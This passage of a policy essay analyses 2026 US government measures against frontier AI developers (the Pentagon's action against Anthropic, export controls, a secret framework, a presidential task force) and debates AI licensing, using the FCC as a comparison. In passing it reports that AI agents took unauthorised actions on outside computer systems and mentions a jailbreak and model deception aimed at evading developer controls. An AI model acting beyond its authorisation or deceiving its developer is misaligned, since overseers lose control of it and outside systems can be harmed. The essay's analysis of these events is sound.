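The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted, and Lin's account explains more of the evidence. A company's refusal of a contract term is a good reason to end the contract, and perhaps to remove its product from military systems, but it doesn't explain why the Food and Drug Administration's contractors should avoid the company, or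 why the president called its employees "nut jobs". The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion, for which the government's explanation is more plausible.

Outside lawyers have criticised both decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, accused the appeals court of turning a defence against foreign spies into a way to coerce American contractors.

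On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's summary and list of court filings, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

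Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that, for now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban on Anthropic. Neither court addressed the public release of models, which the government restricted in June by other means.

### The June order and the export controls

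Anthropic announced Mythos in April and warned that it was extremely good at hacking. The company briefed officials before letting anyone outside use the model, then let selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA were soon using it too.

The government's first formal response was Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, which called for a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", the most capable general-purpose models. A president can use an executive order to instruct federal agencies, but not to create a licensing requirement that Congress never authorised. The order acknowledged this limit, stating that nothing in the relevant section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

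Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to them. This was consistent with the wording of the order, which only ruled out creating a licensing system under that section. Export controls come from separate laws, which already let the department require a licence to export certain goods or technology. Because an online AI service has users in many countries, export controls can easily disrupt its business at home too.

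The government was worried about the models' hacking ability, and reports also mentioned a jailbreak, a way to get a model to ignore its safety rules. That combination would be a good reason to act quickly, because a company can sell a model capable of breaking into a hospital's computers only if its safeguards reliably stop customers from using it that way. But people find jailbreaks for most models, and many give an attacker little useful help. To judge whether this one justified taking two products off the market, an outsider would need to know what the model did once its safeguards failed.

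The department later lifted the controls and the public regained access, unlike in the closures of RCTV and ABS-CBN, whose frequencies went to other broadcasters. The controls were the strongest action the government took against any model in 2026, and they affected a company that was suing the government at the time.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, objects mainly to the lack of rules. No statute written for AI models specified what level of danger was too high, how long the department could keep a model off the market, or what the developer had to do to bring it back.

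### OpenAI's limited preview

On 26 June OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI did not name any law requiring it to agree to the government's request. Altman, its chief executive, said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could.

On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, 12 days after the preview began. The delay was short, but people with different politics have called the result de facto licensing.

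Later in July there were reports that the White House was choosing who could use new models first. The White House denied this. OpenAI's statement fits either account, because a company can share a list of partners with officials to inform them or to get their approval. Officials decide who gets the advantage of early access only if they can strike names off the list.

### A framework nobody outside could read

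The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, completing the last task in the June order, but did not publish it. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still not public. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

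Several senators wrote to the administration asking for essential information about the framework, but their letter has no legal force. Congressional committees can demand documents, but when the president's party controls a chamber, it usually decides what that chamber's committees investigate.

Some secrecy would be easy to justify. If the government tests whether a model can attack a type of power station, publishing the test might help an attacker or let a company train its model to pass. But this wouldn't justify keeping the review procedure secret, because the government could disclose how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a company can appeal without revealing the tests.

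China has been more open than the US about its requirements. Chinese developers and critics of the government can read the minimum requirements in its published standard for chatbots, although the standard is not a complete guide to officials' decisions.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Seven months earlier, Trump had promised never to do business with Anthropic again.

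Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out the accord. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* linked the announcement to his meeting with AI company leaders the week before. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, is another of its four leaders. Stan (2026) noted on 4 October, in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, that Congress has given the force no powers of its own.

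Clayton may let the industry set up a body to write its own safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). That would give officials less influence over the details but make industry capture easier.

The Super Intelligence Force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents in which their models misbehaved. It warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This is strong language for a body that runs a voluntary programme, but it is understandable, because by then both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on outside computer systems.

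On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Companies face no penalty for missing that date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

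The accord is the least worrying of the government's steps. It applies to six companies at once, the public knows its main deadlines, and nothing in it lets an official block a model. An outside auditor could make it harder to decide for political reasons, by giving a second opinion on whether a model is safe. That would depend largely on whether the government could influence the choice of auditor and whether the auditor's findings were public. But the government kept its other powers, and a company thinking of leaving the accord would remember that the Commerce Department had taken two models off the market in June.

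### What resembles the methods used abroad

The Pentagon's action against Anthropic has the most in common with the foreign cases. Lin used Trump's and Hegseth's social media posts to establish their motive, much as the Inter-American Court used Chávez's public statements about RCTV. In both cases, officials announced the decision publicly first, then described it in more neutral terms in the formal paperwork.

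The government also treated Anthropic differently from similar companies, as Venezuela's did with RCTV. The best evidence is that it conceded Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. The only special risk it could still cite was its lack of trust in Anthropic, which it based partly on what the company had told the press. There is an innocent explanation for part of the difference in treatment, because Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised the concerns that Anthropic did. A buyer can reasonably prefer suppliers that accept its terms, but it doesn't usually forbid them to trade with one that refused.

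The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" broadens an already broad legal term, so a power that Congress created to stop sabotage now covers an American company that openly refuses a contract term. Russia's parliament did something somewhat similar with its foreign-agent law, but the D.C. Circuit judges were interpreting an existing law, and the full court could reverse them.

Government contractors clearly complied in advance. Hegseth's ban on trading with Anthropic never had a legal basis, but companies began looking for alternatives to Claude before any court could rule that it had none. The partner that replaced Claude on the Food and Drug Administration contract had no military reason to do so. Fear that the government might hold a connection to Anthropic against them was enough to make customers switch.

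OpenAI's conduct is harder to classify. It complied with a government request rather than guessing what officials wanted, and a staged release is a normal precaution. But it had just seen what happened to Anthropic's models, and it knew of no published standard for judging when it had done enough.

### What does not fit

Anthropic got a court order within 17 days of suing, and the government obeyed it for the next five months while the case continued. The judge then ruled that the president's appointees had illegally retaliated against a critic. RCTV waited eight years for a comparable judgment. The D.C. Circuit sided with the government, but one of the three judges dissented, and a government win does not by itself show that judges are afraid of the government.

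Former judges, retired military officers, civil-liberties groups and Catholic theologians publicly defended Anthropic in briefs to the D.C. Circuit. Technology trade associations also filed one, even though their members sell to the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's main competitors, also supported the company, but only in their personal capacities.

The June and July events also lack a clear political pattern. If the administration had only wanted to hurt Anthropic, it would have had no reason to hold back OpenAI's model two weeks later by initially limiting it to a small group of partners. OpenAI had just gained a Pentagon contract, and a friendly official could have let it take Anthropic's customers while Mythos and Fable were unavailable. The restriction on OpenAI suggests that officials were at least partly concerned about hacking.

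The government still treated OpenAI more gently, asking it to delay GPT-5.6 after having issued Anthropic a legal order. Politics or timing could explain the difference. Anthropic's models were already in public use, so it was too late to ask for a delay. GPT-5.6 had not been released, and OpenAI agreed to wait.

No one has shown that any of these steps closed a news organisation, helped a party in an election or forced a model to praise the president. The government and Anthropic were arguing about weapons, surveillance and hacking, which any government would want to control. A ruler could use the same powers for worse purposes, which is a reason to worry about them, but that possibility doesn't show how officials used them in 2026.

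### What outsiders can't know

The export controls are a real example of the hard case in which a company has a plausible safety problem and the president also dislikes the company. Trump's hostility to Anthropic in February and the models' unusual skill at hacking are both documented. We can't tell from either fact what the Commerce Department would have done if a friendlier company had released the same models with the same weakness.

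Lin could examine the Pentagon's motives because the law required the government to hand over its file. She found a thin memo, a suspicious sequence of dates and an email that contradicted the official story. No such record is public for the decisions of June and July, so outsiders can't compare the test results of the Anthropic and OpenAI models, or see which officials approved GPT-5.6 and what they asked for in return. The government's files might show a careful security review, or that someone in the White House had decided the result in advance.

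The absence of refusals isn't reassuring either, because companies that comply before being asked may leave no record of it. Since the framework is secret, even an official who followed it scrupulously would have trouble proving that to anyone outside the government.

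## Would a licensing law create the danger or limit one that already exists?

In June 2026 the US government took two AI models off the market without a licensing law. Some people who fear an abusive president think this shows that Congress would be foolish to give such a president a power designed for AI. Others with the same fear think it shows that the president already has the power, and that only a law can limit it.

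### How a later leader could redefine the risks

Dwarkesh Patel argued against creating an AI regulator in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, published on Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Laws on frontier AI would probably rely on terms such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk". Patel thinks these terms are so vague that they would give a power-hungry leader a "fully loaded bazooka". For example, if a model told users that the president's tariffs were a mistake, officials could call it manipulative and block it.

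In Patel's most worrying example, a developer trains its model to refuse requests to spy on the whole population or help prosecute the president's enemies. An official could call this an autonomy risk, because the model is following its own judgment, and withhold the licence until the developer removed the training. The excuse would be plausible because safety researchers do worry about AI systems that ignore instructions, above all an instruction to shut down. An examiner can only tell a dangerous refusal from an admirable one by considering what the model refused to do, which a captured examiner would ignore.

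Officials have stretched vague terms before. Patel points out that the Patriot Act of 2001 let the US government obtain records "relevant" to an investigation, and that the National Security Agency used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, on the theory that some would turn out to be relevant. A secret court approved this for years. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use two laws against Anthropic, one meant to keep Chinese components out of military equipment and the other dating from the Korean War. Patel sees no reason to expect more restraint with a law written for AI. In September an appeals court interpreted "manipulate" broadly, which supports that view.

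Careful drafting could rule out some of Patel's examples. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes to define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of "significant death, injury, or damage", which would be hard to apply to opinions about tariffs. Deception would count as a safety incident only if a model deceived its own developer to get around the developer's controls, so openly refusing a police request would not count. But a later leader could exploit either the loose definition of "loss of control", one of the framework's four covered risks, or Anthropic's expectation that the list of risks may need to change.

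Patel admits that no government will leave such a powerful technology unregulated, and he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a leader couldn't abuse. He would rather ban specific harmful acts, such as cyberattacks, and restrict the government's own use of AI for surveillance. The surveillance restrictions would limit a president directly. But a ban on harmful acts works mostly by punishing people afterwards, so it would do little to stop the catastrophes that licensing is meant to prevent.

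### How power could collect around a regulator

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard gave a similar warning in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to the 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee that a pen or a computer is. A regulator that wanted certainty would therefore have to keep the public from using the full model. Employees of a few companies would have full access, and everyone else would get a restricted service. People who wanted power would then look for jobs at those companies, or in the government departments that decided who could build a model. Howard thought a licensing board might become "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

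Howard worried mainly about companies and an undemocratic board, but a president could gain the same power more easily by appointing the board's members. Howard also expected controls to fail, because thieves can easily copy a model and volunteers could train one on thousands of linked home computers. This weakens his argument, since a board whose controls failed would have much less power than he feared. Frontier training still takes enormous data centres, which governments can easily find, so his fear of a powerful board looks more realistic than his expectation that people would get around it.

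Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in Trump's White House, explained in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, how even a weak agency could become powerful. His essay *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* uses the example of the Frontier Model Division, which an early version of California's SB 1047 would have created to receive safety paperwork from developers. On paper, the division could not have approved or refused a model. Legislators dropped it before they passed the bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

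Ball imagines that no catastrophe happens and the division's staff have little to do. Parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and public schools lose pupils. The teachers' union, which is powerful in California, asks legislators to act, and the legislators turn to the division because it knows the most about these models. The division has no authority over schools, but it can re-examine the AI developer's safety paperwork and find it inadequate. It sends a stern letter, perhaps followed by a demand for documents and a lawsuit. At their next session, the grateful legislators give the division more staff and wider powers.

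This story is believable because nobody in it intends any abuse. Ball had interest groups in mind, but a president who controlled the agency's budget and appointments could put even more pressure on it. The story is still hypothetical, and many agencies stay small. The best evidence for it among older licensing systems is Russia's foreign-agent law, which parliament repeatedly extended. That example also suggests that strict limits on an agency may not last, because a leader with a loyal legislature can get them removed.

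A reader of Ball's newsletter reasonably objected that if no agency exists when a scandal breaks, politicians will write a new law in a panic, and it will probably be broader than one they would have written calmly. Events in 2026 were a little like this, except that the panic produced an order instead of a law. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, published four days after the export controls, Ball compared the government's conduct to that of a country with no drug regulation that suddenly bans a medicine indefinitely after a few patients have side effects.

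Ball now wants Congress to pass a law that restricts both the industry and the government. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to get its model approved, not even the officials approving it. He would still rather the government license private auditors than models. He was about to join OpenAI, which the government had just asked to limit a release, so he had an interest in clearer rules. But he had warned so specifically about regulators that his coming to think having no law was worse is still some evidence for a law.

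### The replies from supporters of a law

The investor Marc Andreessen said supporters of regulation were hypocrites because they had asked for government control of AI and then objected when they got it. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026), who has called for more oversight for years, replied by analogy that someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through.

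This answers the charge of hypocrisy but not Patel's objection. The fire chief can demand bribes only because the law lets the chief close streets, so a city that expected a corrupt chief might prefer not to have that law. Most cities can take the risk because drivers can see whether there is a fire. With a frontier model, almost nobody outside the company and the government can check whether the danger is real.

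Wiblin also suggests a test of whether a government is sincerely afraid of AI. A sincere government would presumably make rules for the whole industry, try to stop designs leaking to China, ask Congress for legislation and keep AI researchers on its side. Wiblin found none of this in the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. A licensing law would make the test easier to apply, because every developer would face the same written requirements.

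Amodei called for a power to block models only days before the government used such a power against his company, Anthropic. In *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the government's order met all of Amodei's conditions. The order blocked a model after a third party, Amazon, reported a cybersecurity risk, one of the four risks Amodei had listed. Gyges also considers Anthropic's ability to sue enough protection against political favouritism.

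Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so its report was hardly independent. Gyges is also wrong that Anthropic had never proposed any protection beyond the ordinary courts. In the framework it released alongside Amodei's essay, Anthropic suggests, for example, that an agency might have to sue before it could block a model. But Anthropic presents such protections as options for lawmakers to "mix and match", so a government could adopt the power to block models without them. Gyges shows that the power might then differ little from what happened in June.

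The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, dislikes licensing but thinks informal control is worse. It expects that an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would punish companies the government disliked, and it calls approval before release "deeply flawed". But it points out that the FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under a law that Congress can oversee. The export controls on Anthropic's models, by contrast, rested on spoken evidence, with no report from an expert evaluation. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball adds that the FDA must tell a company in writing what is wrong with its drug, and that the company can appeal within the agency and then in court.

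These are real advantages, but they partly depend on the FDA's long experience and its staff's habits. A new authority under a hostile president might be more like Venezuela's CONATEL, which had a statute and a two-year deadline for deciding RCTV's application but ignored the deadline. A company can cite a statute in court, but the statute doesn't ensure that officials will follow it.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Officials would have to disclose what they had done, the company could go to court, and Congress might be able to override the decision. Most usefully, these checks would apply "regardless of the authority used", so a president couldn't avoid them by calling the restriction an export control.

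Amodei points out that companies, as well as presidents, might abuse AI. Companies have sometimes grown powerful enough to take over a state or act like one, as the East India Company did, so he wants checks on both companies and governments. Without any regulator, a few chief executives whom voters could not remove would decide who got the most powerful models and on what terms.

That is a good argument for regulating the companies, but it doesn't show that they need licences. Publishing safety tests, protecting employees who report dangers and enforcing competition law would also limit a company's power, and give a president less control over releases than licensing would. The argument for licences gets stronger if one company pulls far ahead. Patel, who distrusts both sides, says that if only one company could build overwhelming military AI, it would be unacceptable to leave that company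 in private hands. He opposes government control largely because he expects many competitors. Someone who expects a single winner has much more reason to want a strong regulator, although an aspiring autocrat would also gain much more by capturing it.

### When a law would reduce a president's power

The executive branch already has considerable power over AI companies. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires an export licence, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Patel adds that the government enforces competition law and issues permits for the power plants that data centres need. It could also quietly require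 its other contractors to stop supplying a company it disliked.

These powers have gaps. Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that a foreigner's use of an American model over the internet counts as an export. The Defense Production Act lets officials demand information from companies, but an article in Lawfare argues that Congress meant this power to play only a minor role. A president who simply announced a licensing requirement would probably lose in court because no statute allows it, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026).

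A licensing law would fill that last gap by giving the executive a clear right to hold back any new frontier model, even one sold only to Americans. It would also let an official stop a model by not replying to a licence application. At present, someone has to issue an order, which the company can challenge in court.

A licensing law that leaves a president's existing powers intact makes the president stronger on paper, however fair its procedures are, because the president can use an existing power whenever the new procedure is inconvenient. The law can weaken a president only if it also removes or restricts some of those existing powers.

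Even then, the result depends on how easily officials could abuse the new procedure. Suppose a company whose new model would earn $400 million a week refuses the president a favour. Assume that under existing law, the refusal raises the chance of a ten-week emergency ban by five percentage points. The company's expected loss is then 5% of $4 billion, or $200 million. Officials could delay a licence much more easily, so assume that under the new law, the refusal raises the chance of a delay by 30 points.

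| What the law does | What officials can threaten | Cost of the threat to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because Congress passes no law | Ten-week ban | $200 million |
| Adds licences, with delays of up to four weeks | Ban and delay | $680 million |
| Adds licences, with delays of up to one week | Ban and delay | $320 million |
| Replaces the ban with licences, with delays of up to four weeks | Delay only | $480 million |
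| Replaces the ban with licences, with delays of up to one week | Delay only | $120 million |

The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that the company would fear the longest delay and that the two threats can be added together. But they show that replacing the old power isn't enough, because a four-week delay that officials can easily arrange may frighten a company more than a ten-week ban they would rarely dare to use. In this example, a president loses power only under the law that both abolishes the emergency ban and keeps delays very short.

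Courts might treat a new law as a limit on older powers even if it didn't say so. When President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because Congress had considered giving the government such a power and decided not to. But it would be safer for Congress to state that the new procedure is the only lawful way to block a model.

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from 2026, shows how a reasonable law can add to executive power. It would let a federal agency license private auditors of AI companies and write rules for them, though it would not require licences for models. It would also suspend state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years, so the states would lose power while the federal government gained it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objects to suspending so many state laws but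 welcomes the new federal powers, arguing that the government can't build expertise in a few days once a crisis has started. That is a good reason to pass such a law, but it would not reassure Patel.

The answer also depends on the country. The US government can already reach the leading developers through several old laws, which a well-written statute could replace. A government without such powers would gain a new one from any licensing law. In either case, the statute limits the danger only if the leader obeys it and the legislature refuses to weaken it later. Those conditions are least likely to hold under the kind of leader the law is meant to restrain.

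### Why an AI authority could be easier to capture

Older licensing systems are only a rough guide to this danger, because AI companies differ from broadcasters, phone companies and NGOs. Most obviously, there are far fewer leading AI developers than NGOs. India's home ministry cancelled more than 20,000 NGO registrations, but a president could influence most of the frontier AI market by pressuring three or four companies.

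These companies could resist together, but they may prefer to cooperate with the government. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the leading developers could gain protection from newer competitors by becoming the government's "trusted partners", a status that the president's June order mentions without defining. Just Security reported that the law firm A&O Shearman has already advised companies to approach officials early to improve their chances of gaining that status. The small number of companies makes capture much easier, and it makes favouritism harder to prove because there are few similar decisions to compare.

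Secret evidence is probably an even greater advantage for a ruler. Under the June order, the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models the voluntary framework covers. Hungary's Media Council had to publish its complaints about Klubrádió, so anyone could see that a five-minute difference between two forms was trivial. The EU's judges could also compare the fault with the penalty, which they could not have done if the fault had been a state secret.

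Outsiders can still test a model already on sale. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak behind the June order had revealed only minor flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Independent researchers could check a claim like that. But a licensing authority would mostly deal with models it has never allowed anyone to use, and outside researchers can't check claims about those.

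Short product cycles also make a ruler's threats much more effective. Ball notes in *What Should Be Done* that a model earns back much of its cost within a few months, so even a brief delay uses up part of that time. But short cycles also make it harder to destroy a company for good. Unlike RCTV, which never got its frequency back, a developer that loses one release can compete again with its next model.

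### Why it could be harder

AI developers are much richer than most of the organisations that earlier rulers attacked. Klubrádió's debts exceeded its assets, while Anthropic could afford to fight the government in two courts at once. AI developers also have customers around the world, so a political decision against one developer can damage the country's whole AI industry. After the June order, a Japanese AI lab advertised its model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to another article in Lawfare. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to consider models they could run themselves.

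Ball warns that the economic damage could spread much further. Companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world, and many energy and manufacturing projects depend on demand from those data centres. If investors lost confidence in that demand, the president could face a financial panic. That risk gives the president a strong reason not to close a leading company or keep its models off the market for long.

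Wealth and global sales protect companies fairly well from destruction, but much less from quiet demands for favours. A rich company has more to lose from a delay, and investors won't panic over a small change in what a chatbot says about the president. Foreign customers can even make a company more vulnerable. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreigners, so an order about foreigners forced it to cut off everyone.

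Freely downloadable models are a better protection for users. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can copy it, whereas viewers who lost RCTV could not copy the channel. If a ruler had the leading chatbots censored, users could switch to a downloaded model, which nobody could withdraw. An opposition party could do the same if the authority denied it early access to a new system, though the downloaded model would usually be somewhat less capable.

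Open models make it considerably harder to control what people can read and ask, but this protection has limits. Most people will use whatever chatbot comes with their phone or their job, as most Venezuelans watched ordinary television, so a ruler could influence millions of voters without reaching the few who run their own models. Many of the best downloadable models also come from China, where developers have political tests of their own to pass. Open models do almost nothing to stop a ruler from using AI against the public, because rulers can download them too. Patel expects that within about a year of any new capability, an open model will be good enough for tasks such as monitoring camera footage, so a government that wants mass surveillance won't need Anthropic's or OpenAI's permission.

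Governments also need frontier AI companies in a way that Chávez never needed RCTV. He could replace a television channel with a state channel overnight, even if few people wanted to watch the new one. The US government can't build a frontier model that quickly. While the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a risk, other officials were discussing how to use its newest model.

For now this gives the companies only modest protection, because the government needs the industry more than it needs any one company. OpenAI had a Pentagon agreement within about a day of Anthropic's exclusion. A company well ahead of its competitors would be much safer from a president, but it would also be much closer to the kind of power Amodei compares to the East India Company's.

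## Would an independent commission resist a determined president?

Lawmakers who want to keep a regulator out of a president's control usually make it an independent commission. The United States has used this design since 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railways. The president still chooses the members, with the Senate's consent, so politics still has a role, but the design is meant to make a takeover slow and visible.

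The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, has most of the usual parts.

| Part of the design | What it should prevent | What the FCC has |
|---|---|---|
| Several members | One loyal official deciding alone | Five seats, three of them filled in November 2026 |
| Staggered terms | A new president replacing everyone at once | Five-year terms that end in different years |
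| Party balance | One party deciding without an opponent in the room | At most three members from one party |
| Removal protection | The president dismissing a member over a decision | None in the statute |
| Its own budget | The president cutting off money as a punishment | Fees from companies, though Congress sets the amount |

Staggered terms matter most early in a presidency. If a commission has five members and one term ends each year, a president who inherits only opponents can't appoint a majority until the third year. With seven members and seven-year terms, it takes until the fourth year. But these delays depend on removal protection, because a president who can dismiss members at will can remove a hostile majority on the first day.

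Party balance is a limited safeguard because a president can leave the other party's seats empty or nominate independents who agree with the White House. In November 2026, the FCC had two Republicans and one Democrat (Commander 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*).

The FCC is an imperfect test of the full design because its commissioners lack removal protection. Still, politicians and lawyers treated it as independent for most of its history.

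### Nixon and the Washington Post's television stations

President Richard Nixon saw broadcast licences as a way to hurt the Washington Post. On 15 September 1972, while the paper was reporting on the Watergate burglary, he told aides in a recorded White House conversation that it would have "damnable, damnable problems" because its owner had television licences to renew.

The Washington Post Company owned two stations in Florida. Stations then had to renew their licences every three years, and anyone could apply to replace them. Around New Year 1973, three groups challenged the company's licence in Jacksonville and a fourth challenged its licence in Miami. One of the challengers had been finance chairman of Nixon's Florida campaign. Katharine Graham, who ran the company, wrote in her memoir, *Personal History* (1997), that more than 30 Florida stations were up for renewal and only hers faced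 challenges. Nobody proved that the White House had organised the challenges.

By Graham's account, the company spent over $1 million on lawyers, and its shares fell from $38 to about $17. Most American shares fell in 1973 and 1974, so the challenges can't explain the whole drop. The challenges lasted about two and a half years and all failed, but Nixon had resigned by the time they ended.

The FCC didn't take away the stations' licences, so in that sense it resisted the president. But its ordinary procedure did a lot of damage without any commissioner having to help him. In 1996 Congress lengthened licences to eight years and stopped competitors from applying for a frequency at renewal. Those changes probably protected broadcasters from a president like Nixon better than the commissioners' independence had, at least until a chairman found a way to start a renewal early.

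### Merger conditions and a late-night comedian

President Trump made Brendan Carr, already a commissioner, chairman of the FCC in January 2025. That year Paramount, which owned CBS, needed the commission's approval to transfer its station licences in an $8 billion merger with the film company Skydance. Trump was meanwhile suing CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in 2024. Paramount settled for $16 million in early July.

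Skydance then promised the FCC that CBS would reflect a range of political viewpoints and have no diversity programmes. It also promised to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to examine complaints of bias. The commission approved the merger on 24 July by two votes to one. Carr welcomed the promises, arguing that Americans no longer trusted the national news media to report fairly. He denied that the lawsuit had affected the review. Anna Gomez, the Democratic commissioner, objected that the government was taking control of newsroom decisions.

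The law forbids the FCC from censoring broadcasters, so an order to put an ombudsman in a newsroom would have been hard to defend in court. Skydance offered to appoint one, so the FCC did not have to order it. A company that volunteers for a condition has little reason to challenge it later, so a court may never review it.

In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), objected on a podcast to remarks by Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night host on ABC, about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said "we can do this the easy way or the hard way", and suggested that the FCC would have more work to do if companies didn't act. The same day Nexstar and Sinclair, which own many of the local stations that carry ABC, dropped Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it. Nexstar needed the FCC's approval to buy a competitor, but said it had decided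 to drop the show without consulting the commission. ABC brought Kimmel back six days later, after a public outcry.

The Kimmel affair bypassed most of the commission's safeguards. The commissioners didn't vote. Carr needed no evidence and issued no order that ABC could have challenged in court. He spoke on a podcast, and companies that depended on his agency acted within hours.

The Senate Commerce Committee questioned Carr about this on 17 December 2025. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, had called the hearing because of the Kimmel affair (TheWrap, *FCC Updates Website in Real-Time to Reflect Brendan Carr’s Testimony*). Carr said the FCC was not formally an independent agency because its members "do not have for cause removal protections" (Dillon, 2025, *What does it mean if the FCC isn’t independent?*). The other Republican commissioner, Olivia Trusty, agreed with him (Broadband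 Breakfast, 2025, *Senators Press FCC Chair for First Time Since Kimmel Controversy*). Within minutes, the FCC removed the word "independent" from its website. Carr would not tell the senators whether he had discussed with the White House using the agency against critics (NOTUS, *The FCC Chair Says It’s ‘Not an Independent Agency’*).

Carr defends his conduct on legal grounds. Broadcasters must serve the public interest in return for using public frequencies, and he told the senators that the Supreme Court didn't regard enforcing this duty as censorship, according to Michigan Public (2025). The court did uphold a rule in 1969 that made broadcasters present both sides of public controversies, but that rule applied to every station. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ calls on FCC commission to recommit to independence* (2025) lists investigations of major broadcasters under Carr and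 threats to revoke local licences over coverage and block mergers because of content.

### The early review of ABC's licences

On 28 April 2026 the FCC went further and ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for new licences within a month, although the old ones were due to expire between 2028 and 2031, according to Axios' *FCC orders review of ABC's broadcast licenses* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that Melania Trump had just objected to a joke Kimmel made about her, and that the president had called for ABC to fire him. No major broadcaster had received such an order in 50 years, according to Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026).

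Carr said the order had nothing to do with Kimmel. The FCC had been investigating whether the diversity policies of Disney, ABC's owner, amounted to discrimination, and he accused Disney of evading its requests for documents. The investigation was already about a year old, which gives his explanation some support. But the FCC could have kept demanding documents without putting eight licences in question. Griffis and Kishan (2026) report in *ABC License Renewal Call Surprised FCC Staff and Shattered Norms* that the decision surprised the commission's staff.

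The FCC's Media Bureau issued the order, according to TV Technology's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026). The bureau's staff work under the chairman and can issue many orders without a commission vote. A multi-member commission protects a company only from decisions its members must make together. If an AI authority's chair could reopen a licence or demand more tests without a vote, the other members would matter much less.

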